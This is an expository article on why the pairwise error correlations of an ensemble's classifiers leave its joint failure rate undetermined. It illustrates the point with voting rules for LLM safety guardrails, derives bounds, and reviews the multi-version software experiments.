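# Pairwise error correlations and the joint failure rate of classifier ensembles

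## Classifiers, errors and the rules that combine them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might identify the species in a photograph or label a message "harmful" or "acceptable". An ensemble is a group of classifiers that all classify the same inputs, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one. People build ensembles in the hope that the members will make mistakes on different inputs, so that the rest of the group can correct any one member's error. How well this works depends on how often members are wrong on the same input.

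A useful running example is safety classifiers, also called guardrails, which *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes as models that check users' prompts and a language model's responses for harmful content, and so determine whether the system complies or refuses. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, includes a message saying that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, taken from a test set of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B let it pass, perhaps because it contains no slur. A website that relied on OLMo alone would have published the message, but a majority vote of the three would have blocked it. On another message the majority might be wrong and OLMo right. There may also be harmful messages that all three let through, which voting among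 them would not stop.

### Counting errors

Counting errors requires inputs whose correct labels are already known. A classifier's error record is a list with one entry per input, 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. For example, three classifiers, A, B and C, might each label the same ten harmful messages. Every error is then a miss.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
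|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Members wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A classifier's error rate is the share of inputs it gets wrong. A is wrong on messages 4, 7, 8 and 10, so its error rate is 0.4. B and C have the same error rate.

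The pairwise co-error rate is the share of inputs on which two given classifiers are both wrong. A and B are both wrong on messages 7 and 10, which gives 0.2. The other two pairs also come to 0.2. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, call this quantity the double fault. (They code a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the reverse of the table above, but the results come out the same.)

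The error correlation compares the co-error rate with what chance would produce. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two error records. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the co-error rate is c, then

ρ = (c − e₁e₂) / √( e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂) ).

For A and B, the correlation is (0.2 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.17. The correlation is zero when two classifiers are both wrong exactly as often as the product of their error rates implies, and 1 when their error records are identical. It is negative when their errors tend to fall on different inputs. When the error rates are known, the formula also gives c from ρ, so a table of pairwise correlations holds the same information as a table of co-error rates.

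The joint failure rate, written β, is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. All three classifiers are wrong only on message 10, so β = 0.1.

When realistic traffic mixes harmful and acceptable messages, each of these quantities has one version for the harmful messages and another for the acceptable ones. If 5% of messages are harmful, and a classifier misses 10% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 2.4%. This figure mostly reflects the false alarms and hides the 10% miss rate. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a guardrail benchmark, therefore reports recall (the share of harmful inputs that a model catches) separately from the false positive rate. Co-error rates and β should also be reported separately for harmful and acceptable messages.

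A classifier counts as wrong when it disagrees with the label, but the label itself can be wrong. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a review of 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of its output guard. The developers judged 66.6% to be genuine model errors, 19.4% to be mislabelled items and 18.1% to be disagreements about policy (the shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes). Mislabelling is a worse problem for joint failure rates than for single error rates, because a mislabelled item tends to count against every competent member at once.

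*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for three guardrails applied to the same sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.60, while Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. On the 257,210 sentences that simpler filters had left unflagged, the guardrails each returned between 3,921 and 10,800 "unsafe" verdicts. These figures show that the guardrails are far from interchangeable, but not how often two of them are wrong together, because two models that agree may both be right.

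### Rules for combining verdicts

The most cautious rule for a safety system is to flag a message if any member flags it. This system misses a harmful message only when every member misses it, so its miss rate is exactly β as measured on harmful inputs. In the table, only message 10 gets through. On acceptable messages, however, a single member's false alarm makes the whole system wrong. If the system instead flags a message only when all members flag it, a false alarm requires every member to err, but a single member's miss lets a harmful message through, as happens with seven of the ten messages in the table (4 to 10). Which rule is preferable depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

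A majority vote fails when more than half the members are wrong. With A, B and C, this happens on messages 7 to 10, an error rate of 0.4, so the vote does no better here than A alone. The condition applies strictly only when there are two labels, because all wrong members must then give the same verdict. With many labels, if the rule is to take the most common answer, two correct members out of five can decide the vote when the other three each give a different wrong answer.

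A weighted vote gives better members more influence, and it fails when the members in error hold more than half the total weight. With three members and two labels, weights change the outcome only if one member holds more than half the total weight and so decides every vote. Otherwise any two members outvote the third, as they would without weights. Weights matter more in larger groups. Kuncheva and Rodríguez describe the majority and weighted majority votes as the most widespread choices when classifiers output labels, and they count the fact that the plain majority vote needs no tuning among its advantages.

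In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes only the cases on which it is uncertain to a stronger, more expensive one. The cascade fails when the first model is wrong but confident, because the second model never receives the input. It also fails when the first model is uncertain and the second is wrong, even if the first model's own prediction was correct. A cascade can therefore fail even when one of its two models is right, and its quality depends on whether the first model's confidence drops on the inputs it gets wrong. It also needs a confidence score, and *Poly-Guard* notes that some commercial guardrails, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, return a verdict without one.

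A router uses the query to select which model will answer it, usually before any model has run. It fails whenever the selected model is wrong on that query, even if every other model in the ensemble would have been right.

These are all selection rules, meaning that they always output the answer of some member. Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the accuracy of a selection rule cannot exceed 1 − β, because the rule has no right answer to select when every member is wrong. A hypothetical perfect selector, which finds a correct member whenever there is one, would reach that limit exactly. The rule "flag if any member flags" matches the perfect selector on harmful messages, and "flag only if all members flag" matches it on acceptable messages. A real system cannot switch between the two rules as needed, because it would have to know already whether the message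 was harmful.

Some combining rules, such as averaging the members' confidences, fall outside this class. Suppose two classifiers assign confidences to three labels, one giving 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the other 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the ensemble chooses the second label, which neither member ranked first. Averaging can therefore give the right label when every member is wrong. This cannot happen with only two labels, because the average favours a label only if at least one member does.

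If one knew the probability of every possible pattern of right and wrong answers, one would not have to choose among these rules by taste. For each combination of verdicts, one could output the label that is more probable given those verdicts. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives this as the rule that minimises the probability of error. But the rule requires the joint distribution of the errors, which is usually unknown.

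### What independence would predict

When the joint distribution of errors is unknown, the usual approach is to assume that the members err independently, meaning that whether one is wrong on an input has no bearing on whether the others are. Their probabilities then multiply. If three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful inputs, all three miss the same input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, so a majority misses 2.8% of harmful inputs. All three catch it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so at least one member misses the other 27.1% of harmful inputs.

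| Rule | Misses a harmful message when | Misses in the ten-message table | Misses if three independent members each miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any member flags | all three miss it | 1 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Majority vote | two or three miss it | 4 of 10 | 2.8% |
| Flag only if all flag | at least one misses it | 7 of 10 | 27.1% |

The numbers in the first two rows are good, and they improve quickly as the group grows. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, considers a majority vote among independent classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, and gives its accuracy as 97.2% with three classifiers and 99.91% with nine. People understandably assume independence first, since it requires only the individual error rates, which developers measure anyway, and gives an exact answer for a group of any size.

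Classifier errors are also unlikely to be independent. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, points out that classifiers in an ensemble typically learn from the same training data and aim at the same target, so some correlation among them is to be expected. Classifiers built on different language models may share errors too. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard is built on Llama-2-7B, ShieldGemma on Gemma-2 and WildGuard on Mistral-7B, which come from three different companies. If the developers of these guardrails trained them on similar examples of harm, they may well have the same gaps. Some messages, such as an exclusionary sentence in polite words, are also hard for nearly any classifier.

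The uncertainty is large even with two members. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2% (ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm). If their errors were independent, about 17% of harmful items would be missed by both. But the two miss rates alone allow any co-error rate from zero, where each catches everything the other misses, to 34.5%, where ShieldGemma misses everything that Llama Guard misses.

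Dependence between classifiers can make a majority vote more or less accurate. The ten-message table is one of 28 possible arrangements that Kuncheva and colleagues enumerated for three classifiers that are each right on exactly six of ten inputs. Across these arrangements, the vote's accuracy ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 0.648 under independence. The vote is more accurate than under independence in twelve arrangements and less accurate than a single classifier in five. All 28 have the same three error rates, so a designer cannot tell from error rates alone whether voting will help or hurt.

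The natural repair is to measure dependence as well, and the customary way to do so is pair by pair. The double fault and the error correlation still appear in *CopRoute* (2026), a paper on choosing sets of language models, as the measures of whether classifiers fail together. For one way of combining, pairs really are enough. Tumer and Ghosh, in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, analysed the averaging of N classifiers' numerical outputs. They looked at the added error, the part that exceeds what even an ideal classifier would make on the same data. If the members' output errors are unbiased and equally variable, with average pairwise correlation δ, averaging multiplies the added error by (1 + δ(N − 1))/N. For three members the factor is one third when δ is 0, two thirds when δ is 0.5, and 1 when δ is 1, where nothing is gained. Only pairs enter the formula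 because the calculation runs through the variance of a sum, and a variance depends on its terms two at a time. (Their δ correlates numerical output errors, not right-or-wrong records, so one cannot simply put ρ in its place.)

In a joint failure, all the members err at once. For two classifiers, the joint failure rate β is their co-error rate, so it can be calculated from their accuracies and the correlation between their errors. Knowing every member's accuracy and every pair's error correlation is not enough to determine β for three or more classifiers.

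## Why pairwise correlations leave the joint failure rate open

Among the 28 arrangements that Kuncheva and colleagues enumerated, two others have the same error rates and co-error rates as the ten-message table, and therefore the same error correlation for every pair. The three arrangements still differ in how many messages all the classifiers miss, so the pairwise correlations don't determine the joint failure rate. The middle row below shows the ten-message table.

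| All three right | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A developer who knew only the error rates and the pairwise figures could not tell which row described the system. If the system flags a message whenever any member does, it misses none of the ten messages in the top row and two in the bottom row.

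### One number too few

Three classifiers can produce eight patterns of right and wrong on an input, from all right to all wrong. Each pattern occurs on some share of the inputs, and the eight shares add up to 1, so seven of them determine the eighth. The three error rates and the three pairwise co-error rates give only six equations for these seven unknowns.

With m classifiers, there are 2^m possible patterns of correct and incorrect answers. The shares of inputs with each pattern must sum to 1, so 2^m − 1 of them are free. The individual error rates and pairwise correlations provide only m + m(m − 1)/2 constraints, so the shortfall grows quickly with m.

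| Classifiers | Free pattern shares | Numbers from error rates and pairs | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 | 968 |

With three classifiers, fixing every individual error rate and pairwise co-error rate still leaves one number free to vary. The middle row of the earlier table results from changing verdicts in the top row so that the all-wrong pattern and each of the three patterns with exactly one error gain one message, while the all-right pattern and each of the three patterns with exactly two errors lose one. Classifier A's error rate stays the same because A is wrong in four of the eight patterns, of which two gain a message and two lose one. The co-error rate of A and B also stays the same because both are wrong in only two patterns, of which one gains a message and the other loses one. The same holds for every other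 classifier and pair. The change affects only β and the number of inputs on which exactly two, exactly one or none of the classifiers are wrong.

The same alternating change works for any number of classifiers. If the probability of the all-wrong pattern rises, the probability of every pattern with one fewer error falls by the same amount, that of every pattern with two fewer rises, and so on. These changes cancel for any smaller group of members, so even a complete record of how often every group of nine fails together would not, in general, determine how often all ten classifiers do.

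Chen proved in June 2026 that error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often three classifiers fail together. The proof uses two distributions in which A and B are each wrong on half the inputs, independently of each other. In the first, C is wrong whenever exactly one of A and B is wrong, and right otherwise, so the three never fail together. In the second, C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, so all three fail together on 25% of inputs. In both distributions, C is wrong half the time and every pair of classifiers is uncorrelated, because C's errors are independent of A's alone and of B's alone. If all three classifiers were fully independent, they would fail together on 12.5% of inputs.

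Each pair has the same table of joint results in both cases, so every statistic calculated from these tables is also the same. This includes the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between two hidden scores, assumed to be normally distributed, that would produce the observed pair of error records. Using a different pairwise measure therefore cannot recover the joint failure rate. Chen extends the example beyond three classifiers by adding more with independent errors.

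None of this mathematics is new, and Chen does not claim that it is. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) note in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* that William Feller credited Sergei Bernstein with one of the earliest examples of three variables that are pairwise but not mutually independent.

The ambiguity in the joint failure rate is still large at realistic error rates, and one can calculate its exact size. It does not depend on a classifier being wrong half the time or erring according to whether exactly one of its neighbours has erred, though neither is true of real classifiers.

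### The limits for three classifiers

Let e_A be classifier A's error rate and c_AB the co-error rate of A and B, with the same notation for the other classifiers and pairs. Given these rates, β determines every pattern's share.

| Pattern | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| All three wrong | β |
| Only A and B wrong | c_AB − β |
| Only A wrong | e_A − c_AB − c_AC + β |
| None wrong | 1 − (e_A + e_B + e_C) + (c_AB + c_AC + c_BC) − β |

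The third line starts with all of A's errors and subtracts those shared with B and those shared with C. This subtracts the joint failures twice, so the line adds β back once. The remaining patterns follow by swapping letters.

Because a share cannot be negative, the second line requires β to be no larger than any of the three co-error rates, and the last line requires it to be no larger than 1 minus the sum of the error rates plus the sum of the co-error rates. The third line requires β to be at least c_AB + c_AC − e_A, and likewise for B and C. β must also be at least zero. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) derives these limits and shows that they are sharp, meaning that every value between them belongs to some possible joint distribution.

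If three safety classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages and each pair misses 4% together, the error correlation for every pair is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or one third. β can be at most 4%, the rate at which each pair fails together, since the last line of the table gives a looser limit of 82%. The lower limit is zero, since 4% + 4% − 10% is negative. So out of a thousand harmful messages, all three classifiers could miss anywhere from none to 40.

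| Share of harmful messages | β = 0 | β = 2% | β = 4% | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Exactly two wrong | 12% | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Exactly one wrong | 6% | 12% | 18% | 24.3% |
| None wrong | 82% | 80% | 78% | 72.9% |
| Majority vote wrong | 12% | 8% | 4% | 2.8% |
| At least one wrong | 18% | 20% | 22% | 27.1% |

The first three columns of figures have the same error rates and correlations. At β = 0, the ensemble has fewer joint failures than independent classifiers would, even though every pair is clearly positively correlated.

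The pairwise co-error rates still narrow the range of possible values for β. The error rates alone would allow β to be as high as 10%, and the pairwise rates lower that limit to 4%. In an ensemble of any size, β can't exceed the smallest pairwise co-error rate, because whenever all members fail, each pair fails too. So if two members almost never miss the same harmful message, an ensemble that flags a message when any member flags it will almost never miss a harmful one, whatever the other members do.

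The joint failure rate has a guaranteed minimum above zero only when the pairwise correlation is high. The following limits apply to three classifiers with 10% error rates and equal co-error rates.

| Pairwise co-error rate | Error correlation | Possible β |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0% to 1% |
| 4% | 0.33 | 0% to 4% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0% to 5% |
| 7% | 0.67 | 4% to 7% |
| 9% | 0.89 | 8% to 9% |
| 10% | 1 | exactly 10% |

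Up to a correlation of 0.44, each classifier has enough errors to share some with one partner and different ones with the other, so the three may never all fail together. Above 0.44, the shared errors must overlap, and some joint failure is certain. The range of possible β is widest at intermediate correlations, which are too high to rule out much joint failure and too low to guarantee it. The pairwise correlations do determine β in some special cases. For example, if two of the three classifiers err on exactly the same inputs, β equals the rate at which either of them errs together with the third.

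Li distinguishes the ordinary uncertainty of a finite sample from a "structural gap", which comes from never looking at three members at once. Collecting more pairwise counts reduces the sampling uncertainty but leaves the structural gap the same size.

Pairwise correlations also leave β open for real classifiers. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) trained small neural networks to predict from census survey records whether a person was employed. Each network learned from different records and features, to make their errors nearly independent. For three of the networks, the paper counts how often each combination of predictions occurred, by true label, on 20,000 records. These counts yield error rates of 14.2%, 30.7% and 29.1%, and co-error rates of 4.6%, 4.2% and 9.0%. All three error correlations are below 0.02, yet these rates alone allow β to be anywhere from 0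 to 4.2%. The three networks were all wrong on 279 records, or 1.4%, which is close to the 1.3% that independence predicts but could not have been inferred from the near-zero correlations alone.

### What joint failures do to a majority vote

A majority of three fails when exactly two members are wrong or when all three are. Adding the three co-error rates counts each input with exactly two errors once, because one pair is wrong on it, and each joint failure three times, because three pairs are. The vote fails only once on such an input, so two of the three counts have to come off:

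majority error = c_AB + c_AC + c_BC − 2β.

In the 10%/4% example, the vote's error rate is 12% − 2β. It ranges from 12%, which is worse than a single classifier, down to 4%.

The minus sign means that, for given error rates and co-error rates, the majority vote is more accurate when joint failures are more common. The vote is wrong whenever at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so a third error on the same input does no further harm. If the pairwise co-errors fall on different inputs, each one produces a separate voting error. If all three pairs err on the same input, their three co-errors produce only one voting error. In the example, the vote beats a single classifier only when β exceeds 1%, ten times the joint failure rate that independence would predict.

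A developer with only pairwise data is therefore uncertain about the miss rates of both rules, which move in opposite directions as β rises. At β = 0, the "flag if any member flags" rule catches every harmful message, while the majority rule misses 12% of them. At β = 4%, both rules miss 4%, because there are no messages on which exactly two members are wrong.

In Corrada-Emmanuel's data, the pairwise error statistics alone are consistent with a majority-vote error rate anywhere from 9.4% to 17.8%. The actual rate was 15.0%, slightly worse than that of the best of the three networks.

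Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, worked out how much dependence between classifiers can raise or lower the accuracy of a majority vote. They measured dependence with Yule's Q, a pairwise statistic that ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero under independence, and identified two extreme patterns. In the "pattern of success", correct majorities have the smallest possible margin, and all members are wrong whenever the majority is wrong, so every correct vote is needed for a majority. In the "pattern of failure", incorrect majorities have the smallest possible margin, and all members are right on the remaining inputs, which gives more correct votes than a majority needs.

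In the ten-input enumeration, the pattern of success has exactly two members right on nine inputs and none right on the tenth, which gives the highest accuracy, 0.9. The pattern of failure has all three right on four inputs and exactly one right on the other six, which gives the lowest, 0.4. The best possible vote includes a joint failure and the worst possible vote has none. (The co-error rates differ here, 0.1 against 0.2, so part of the contrast comes from the pairs. In the table at the start of this section the pairs are equal and the vote still ranges from two errors to six.)

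Kuncheva and colleagues also found that the largest improvement over a single classifier requires all pairs to have the same negative dependence. In their earlier enumeration of three classifiers with 60% accuracy on ten inputs, every possible arrangement beat independent voting only when the average Q was about −0.375 or lower. At 90% accuracy the threshold was −1, the lowest value Q can take. Ruta and Gabrys (2002) argue in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors* that negatively correlated classifiers are very unlikely in real problems. If they are right, these figures are of little practical use.

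Q was a poor guide when dependence was milder. When Kuncheva and colleagues repeated the enumeration with 100 inputs, 41.3% of the 36,151 arrangements beat independent voting and 31.2% did worse than a single classifier. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows which arrangements real classifiers tend to produce. The average Q was negative among the arrangements that beat independent voting and positive among the rest, but in the ten-input version both groups contained Q values scattered over the whole range from −1 to 1.

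### When one error is enough

Some systems fail if any one component does. Li studies one of these, a two-stage security agent in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of attack. Each stage returns a set of candidate labels and fails if the true label is not among them.

For two components the arithmetic is short. Both fail with probability c, and at least one fails with probability e₁ + e₂ − c. Any rise in the co-error rate adds to the first figure and comes off the second by the same amount. Li illustrates this with two stages that each fail 5% of the time and a correlation of 0.298, the average across twelve combinations of language model and dataset. Compared with independence, the chance that at least one stage fails drops from 9.75% to 8.33%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%, nearly seven times as high. (Li calculated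 the second pair of figures to make the comparison and did not test a system with redundant stages.)

So the same positive correlation makes a chain more reliable and a backup less reliable. It has both effects in a pair of safety classifiers that flags a message if either member does. When their misses are correlated, more harmful messages get past both classifiers. But when their false alarms are correlated, the pair flags fewer acceptable messages in total, because both classifiers tend to flag the same ones.

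With three or more members, positive pairwise correlation no longer guarantees either effect. From the last line of the pattern table, the chance that at least one of three members errs is

e_A + e_B + e_C − (c_AB + c_AC + c_BC) + β.

The co-error rates lower it and β raises it again. In the 10%/4% example this is 18% + β.

Li gives a counterexample in which each of three components fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, a correlation of 0.08. In one version, none fails on 4% of inputs, exactly one fails on 69%, and all three fail on 27%. A chain, which fails if any component fails, then fails on 96% of inputs, worse than the 87.5% expected with independent components. In the other version, none fails on 27% of inputs, exactly two fail on 69%, and all three fail on 4%. A backup system, which fails only if all three components fail, then fails on 4% of inputs, better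 than the 12.5% expected under independence, even though the components are positively correlated.

Restoring the familiar rule requires a stronger condition, which statisticians call association. Errors are associated if the covariance is zero or more between any two quantities that never decrease when more members err, such as "at least two members are wrong" and "C is wrong". Li proves that under association the joint failure rate is at least the product of the error rates, and the chance of at least one error is at most its value under independence. Positive pairwise correlations are necessary for association but not sufficient, and one cannot verify it from the pairs alone. However, association follows from some models in which shared difficulty is the only source of dependence, and such models also narrow the limits on β.

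### Higher-order correlations

The number that the pairwise correlations don't determine can be written naturally as a correlation among three variables. In 1961 the statistician Raj Bahadur wrote the joint distribution of several yes-or-no variables as the distribution under independence multiplied by a correction, which has a term for each pair, each group of three, and so on up to the whole group.

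To calculate these terms, put each error record on a common scale. Let x be a classifier's entry in its error record, and let s = √(e(1 − e)), the standard deviation of x. The rescaled record is z = (x − e)/s. The average of z_A·z_B over all inputs is the ordinary error correlation. The average of z_A·z_B·z_C is the third-order correlation, r. Multiplying out the three records gives

β = e_A e_B e_C + e_A s_B s_C ρ_BC + e_B s_A s_C ρ_AC + e_C s_A s_B ρ_AB + s_A s_B s_C r.

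The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, the next three are the contributions of the pairwise correlations, and the last depends on the third-order correlation r, which the pairwise correlations don't determine. In the 10%/4% example, the first term is 0.1%, the three pairwise terms are 0.3% each, and the last is 2.7% × r, so β = 1% + 2.7% × r. The range of β from 0 to 4% corresponds to values of r from about −0.37 to 1.11. (Despite its name, a third-order correlation can exceed 1.) In the coin-toss example, the pairwise terms are zero, and r is −1 when β is zero and 1 when β is 25%.

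A tempting shortcut is to set r to zero, on the grounds that one has no evidence about it. This gives β = 1% in the example, which is a definite claim about how the classifiers behave and not a neutral default. In larger groups it can be impossible. Take ten classifiers with 10% error rates and a correlation of one third between every pair, and set all the higher correlations to zero. Bahadur's formula then multiplies the independent probability that one particular classifier is wrong and the other nine are right by

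1 + ⅓ × (9 × (−1) + 36 × ⅑) = −⅔.

The nine pairs that include the wrong classifier each contribute −1, and the 36 pairs of correct classifiers each contribute one ninth, which makes the probability negative. Ten classifiers with these error rates and pairwise correlations must therefore have some higher-order correlation, but the pairwise correlations do not determine which of the 968 higher-order terms are nonzero.

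A three-way measure does not replace the pairwise ones either. Kuncheva and colleagues devised a version of Q for three classifiers at once and found no clear relationship between it and the accuracy of the vote. This may be because the error of the vote depends on both the co-error rates and β, as the majority identity shows.

### Limits for larger ensembles

For more than three classifiers, the limits take more than a few lines to write out, but a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of all 2^m patterns. The shares must be non-negative, add up to 1, and match the known error rates and co-error rates. Maximising the share of the all-wrong pattern gives the largest possible β, and minimising it gives the smallest. Ramachandra and Natarajan trace this formulation to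 Theodore Hailperin in 1965.

Each such problem has a dual, which shows how pairwise data limit β. For the upper limit, the dual uses a constant, a weight for each member and a weight for each pair. Each input gets a total, which is the constant plus the weights of the members that are wrong and the weights of the pairs that are both wrong. If this total is at least 1 whenever all members are wrong and never negative otherwise, its average over all inputs is at least β. Calculating the average requires only error rates and co-error rates. For example, giving one pair a weight of 1 and setting everything else to zero shows that β cannot exceed that pair's co-error rate. The best choice of constant and weights gives the exact upper limit, so nobody can derive a tighter one from the same data.

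Adding members does not necessarily narrow the range for β. Suppose ten classifiers each err on 10% of inputs and every pair errs together on 4%. If exactly five are wrong on 12% of inputs, exactly four on 10%, and none on the remaining 78%, with the errors spread evenly over the members, then β is zero. If all ten are wrong on 4% of inputs, exactly one on 60%, and none on the remaining 36%, then β is 4%. The range for β is still 0 to 4%, as with three classifiers. The chance that at least one of the ten errs has a wider range, from 22% to 64%.

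The error rate of a majority vote also becomes harder to determine. With five classifiers that have the same 10% individual error rate and 4% joint error rate for each pair, the vote's error rate can be anywhere from 2% to about 13.3%. β and the pairwise rates together determine the vote's error rate for three members but not for five, because a five-member vote can also fail with three or four members wrong. Even if β is known to be zero, the rate can be anywhere from 3.75% to about 13.3%.

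Similar questions arise for juries. Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2009), in *Bounds on the Competence of a Homogeneous Jury*, calculated the lowest and highest probability that a majority of interchangeable jurors is right when the correlations among their votes are unknown. In large juries whose members are not very competent, the lowest probability can be below one half, and the highest may be less than 1.

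The linear program doubles in size with each new classifier, and at twenty members it has more than a million unknowns. Even deciding whether any joint distribution could produce an arbitrary table of error rates and co-error rates is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as working only with the totals of the error rates and of the co-error rates, which makes the program small but generally loosens the limits.

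Another shortcut gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one member errs. It adds up the members' error rates and subtracts the co-error rates of a few pairs, chosen to link all the members without forming a loop. Ten members need nine such pairs, so the limit is 100% − 9 × 4% = 64%, which is exact in this example. Li warns against the more obvious calculation, which subtracts the co-error rates of all pairs. For three or more members, that gives a lower limit, so using it as a safety guarantee would understate the risk. Here it gives 100% − 45 × 4% = −80%.

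Ramachandra and Natarajan solved the case where errors are uncorrelated between every pair of classifiers. If each of three classifiers errs on 10% of inputs, the chance that at least one errs can be as high as 28%. The maximum is 30% when nothing is known about the pairs, and full independence gives exactly 27.1%. They also proved that knowing the pairs are uncorrelated never lowers the maximum by more than a quarter.

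Pairwise uncorrelated errors greatly lower the worst-case joint failure rate, but that rate can still be far above what independence predicts. Ten independent classifiers with 10% error rates would all be wrong on one input in ten billion. If their errors are only pairwise uncorrelated, all ten could be wrong on as many as one input in a hundred.

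## Shared difficulty, common causes and the models built on pairs

The limits on β in the previous section allow for every possible joint distribution. Real errors have causes, and assumptions about those causes can narrow the range.

Some joint failures are coincidences. Others come from shared difficulty, because certain inputs are hard for nearly any classifier. Still others are common-mode failures, in which a single cause defeats every member. For example, if a system cuts off the end of a long message before passing it to three classifiers, all three will miss any harmful content in the missing part, however different they are. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give a mechanical example, an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

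### A difficulty for every input

The standard model of shared difficulty comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several programmers independently write a program from the same specification, and the system outputs the majority result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) examines how often such programs fail together.

They give each input x a number θ(x), the share of a whole population of programmers whose program would fail on it. They call this the intensity of coincident errors, but "difficulty" will do. For classifiers, the population would be all those that developers might have trained for the task. If one draws m members at random from the population, each fails on x with probability θ(x). The draws are independent, so all m fail on x with probability θ(x)^m. Averaging over inputs, in proportion to how often each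 occurs, gives

error rate e = mean of θ, co-error rate c = mean of θ², β = mean of θ^m.

The members err independently on any given input, but their errors are still correlated across inputs. Suppose each member never fails on half the inputs and has a 20% chance of failing on each of the others. Each member's overall error rate is then 10%. Two members fail together on 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all inputs and twice the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. A failure by one member is evidence that the input came from the hard half, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

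In general, c − e² is the variance of θ, and the error correlation is that variance divided by e(1 − e). Eckhardt and Lee prove that the members' errors are independent only if θ is the same for all inputs, apart from inputs that never occur. So programmers who work separately will still produce dependent failures if some inputs are harder than others. Under this model the error correlation can't be negative, which fits Ruta and Gabrys's argument that negatively correlated classifiers are very unlikely in practice.

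These formulas give an average over all the ensembles one might draw. A particular ensemble is either right or wrong on each input, and its β may lie above or below the average. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to hardware, where engineers test a sample of devices to predict the reliability of the one they will install.

They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the dependence. An earlier model of redundant software had included a correlation factor, but it calculated the probabilities of larger joint failures from the pairwise ones, which amounts to assuming independence at the higher orders. The pairwise probabilities fix the means of θ and θ² but not the mean of θ³, which β for three members depends on.

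### The multi-version software experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence. Students wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

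Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th, the reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's, or if it crashed.

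Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But the others failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

| Programs failing on the same test | Tests (out of a million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,138 |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independence predicts about 126 from the individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. The discrepancy is proportionally much larger for three or more programs, which failed together on 704 tests although independence predicts less than one.

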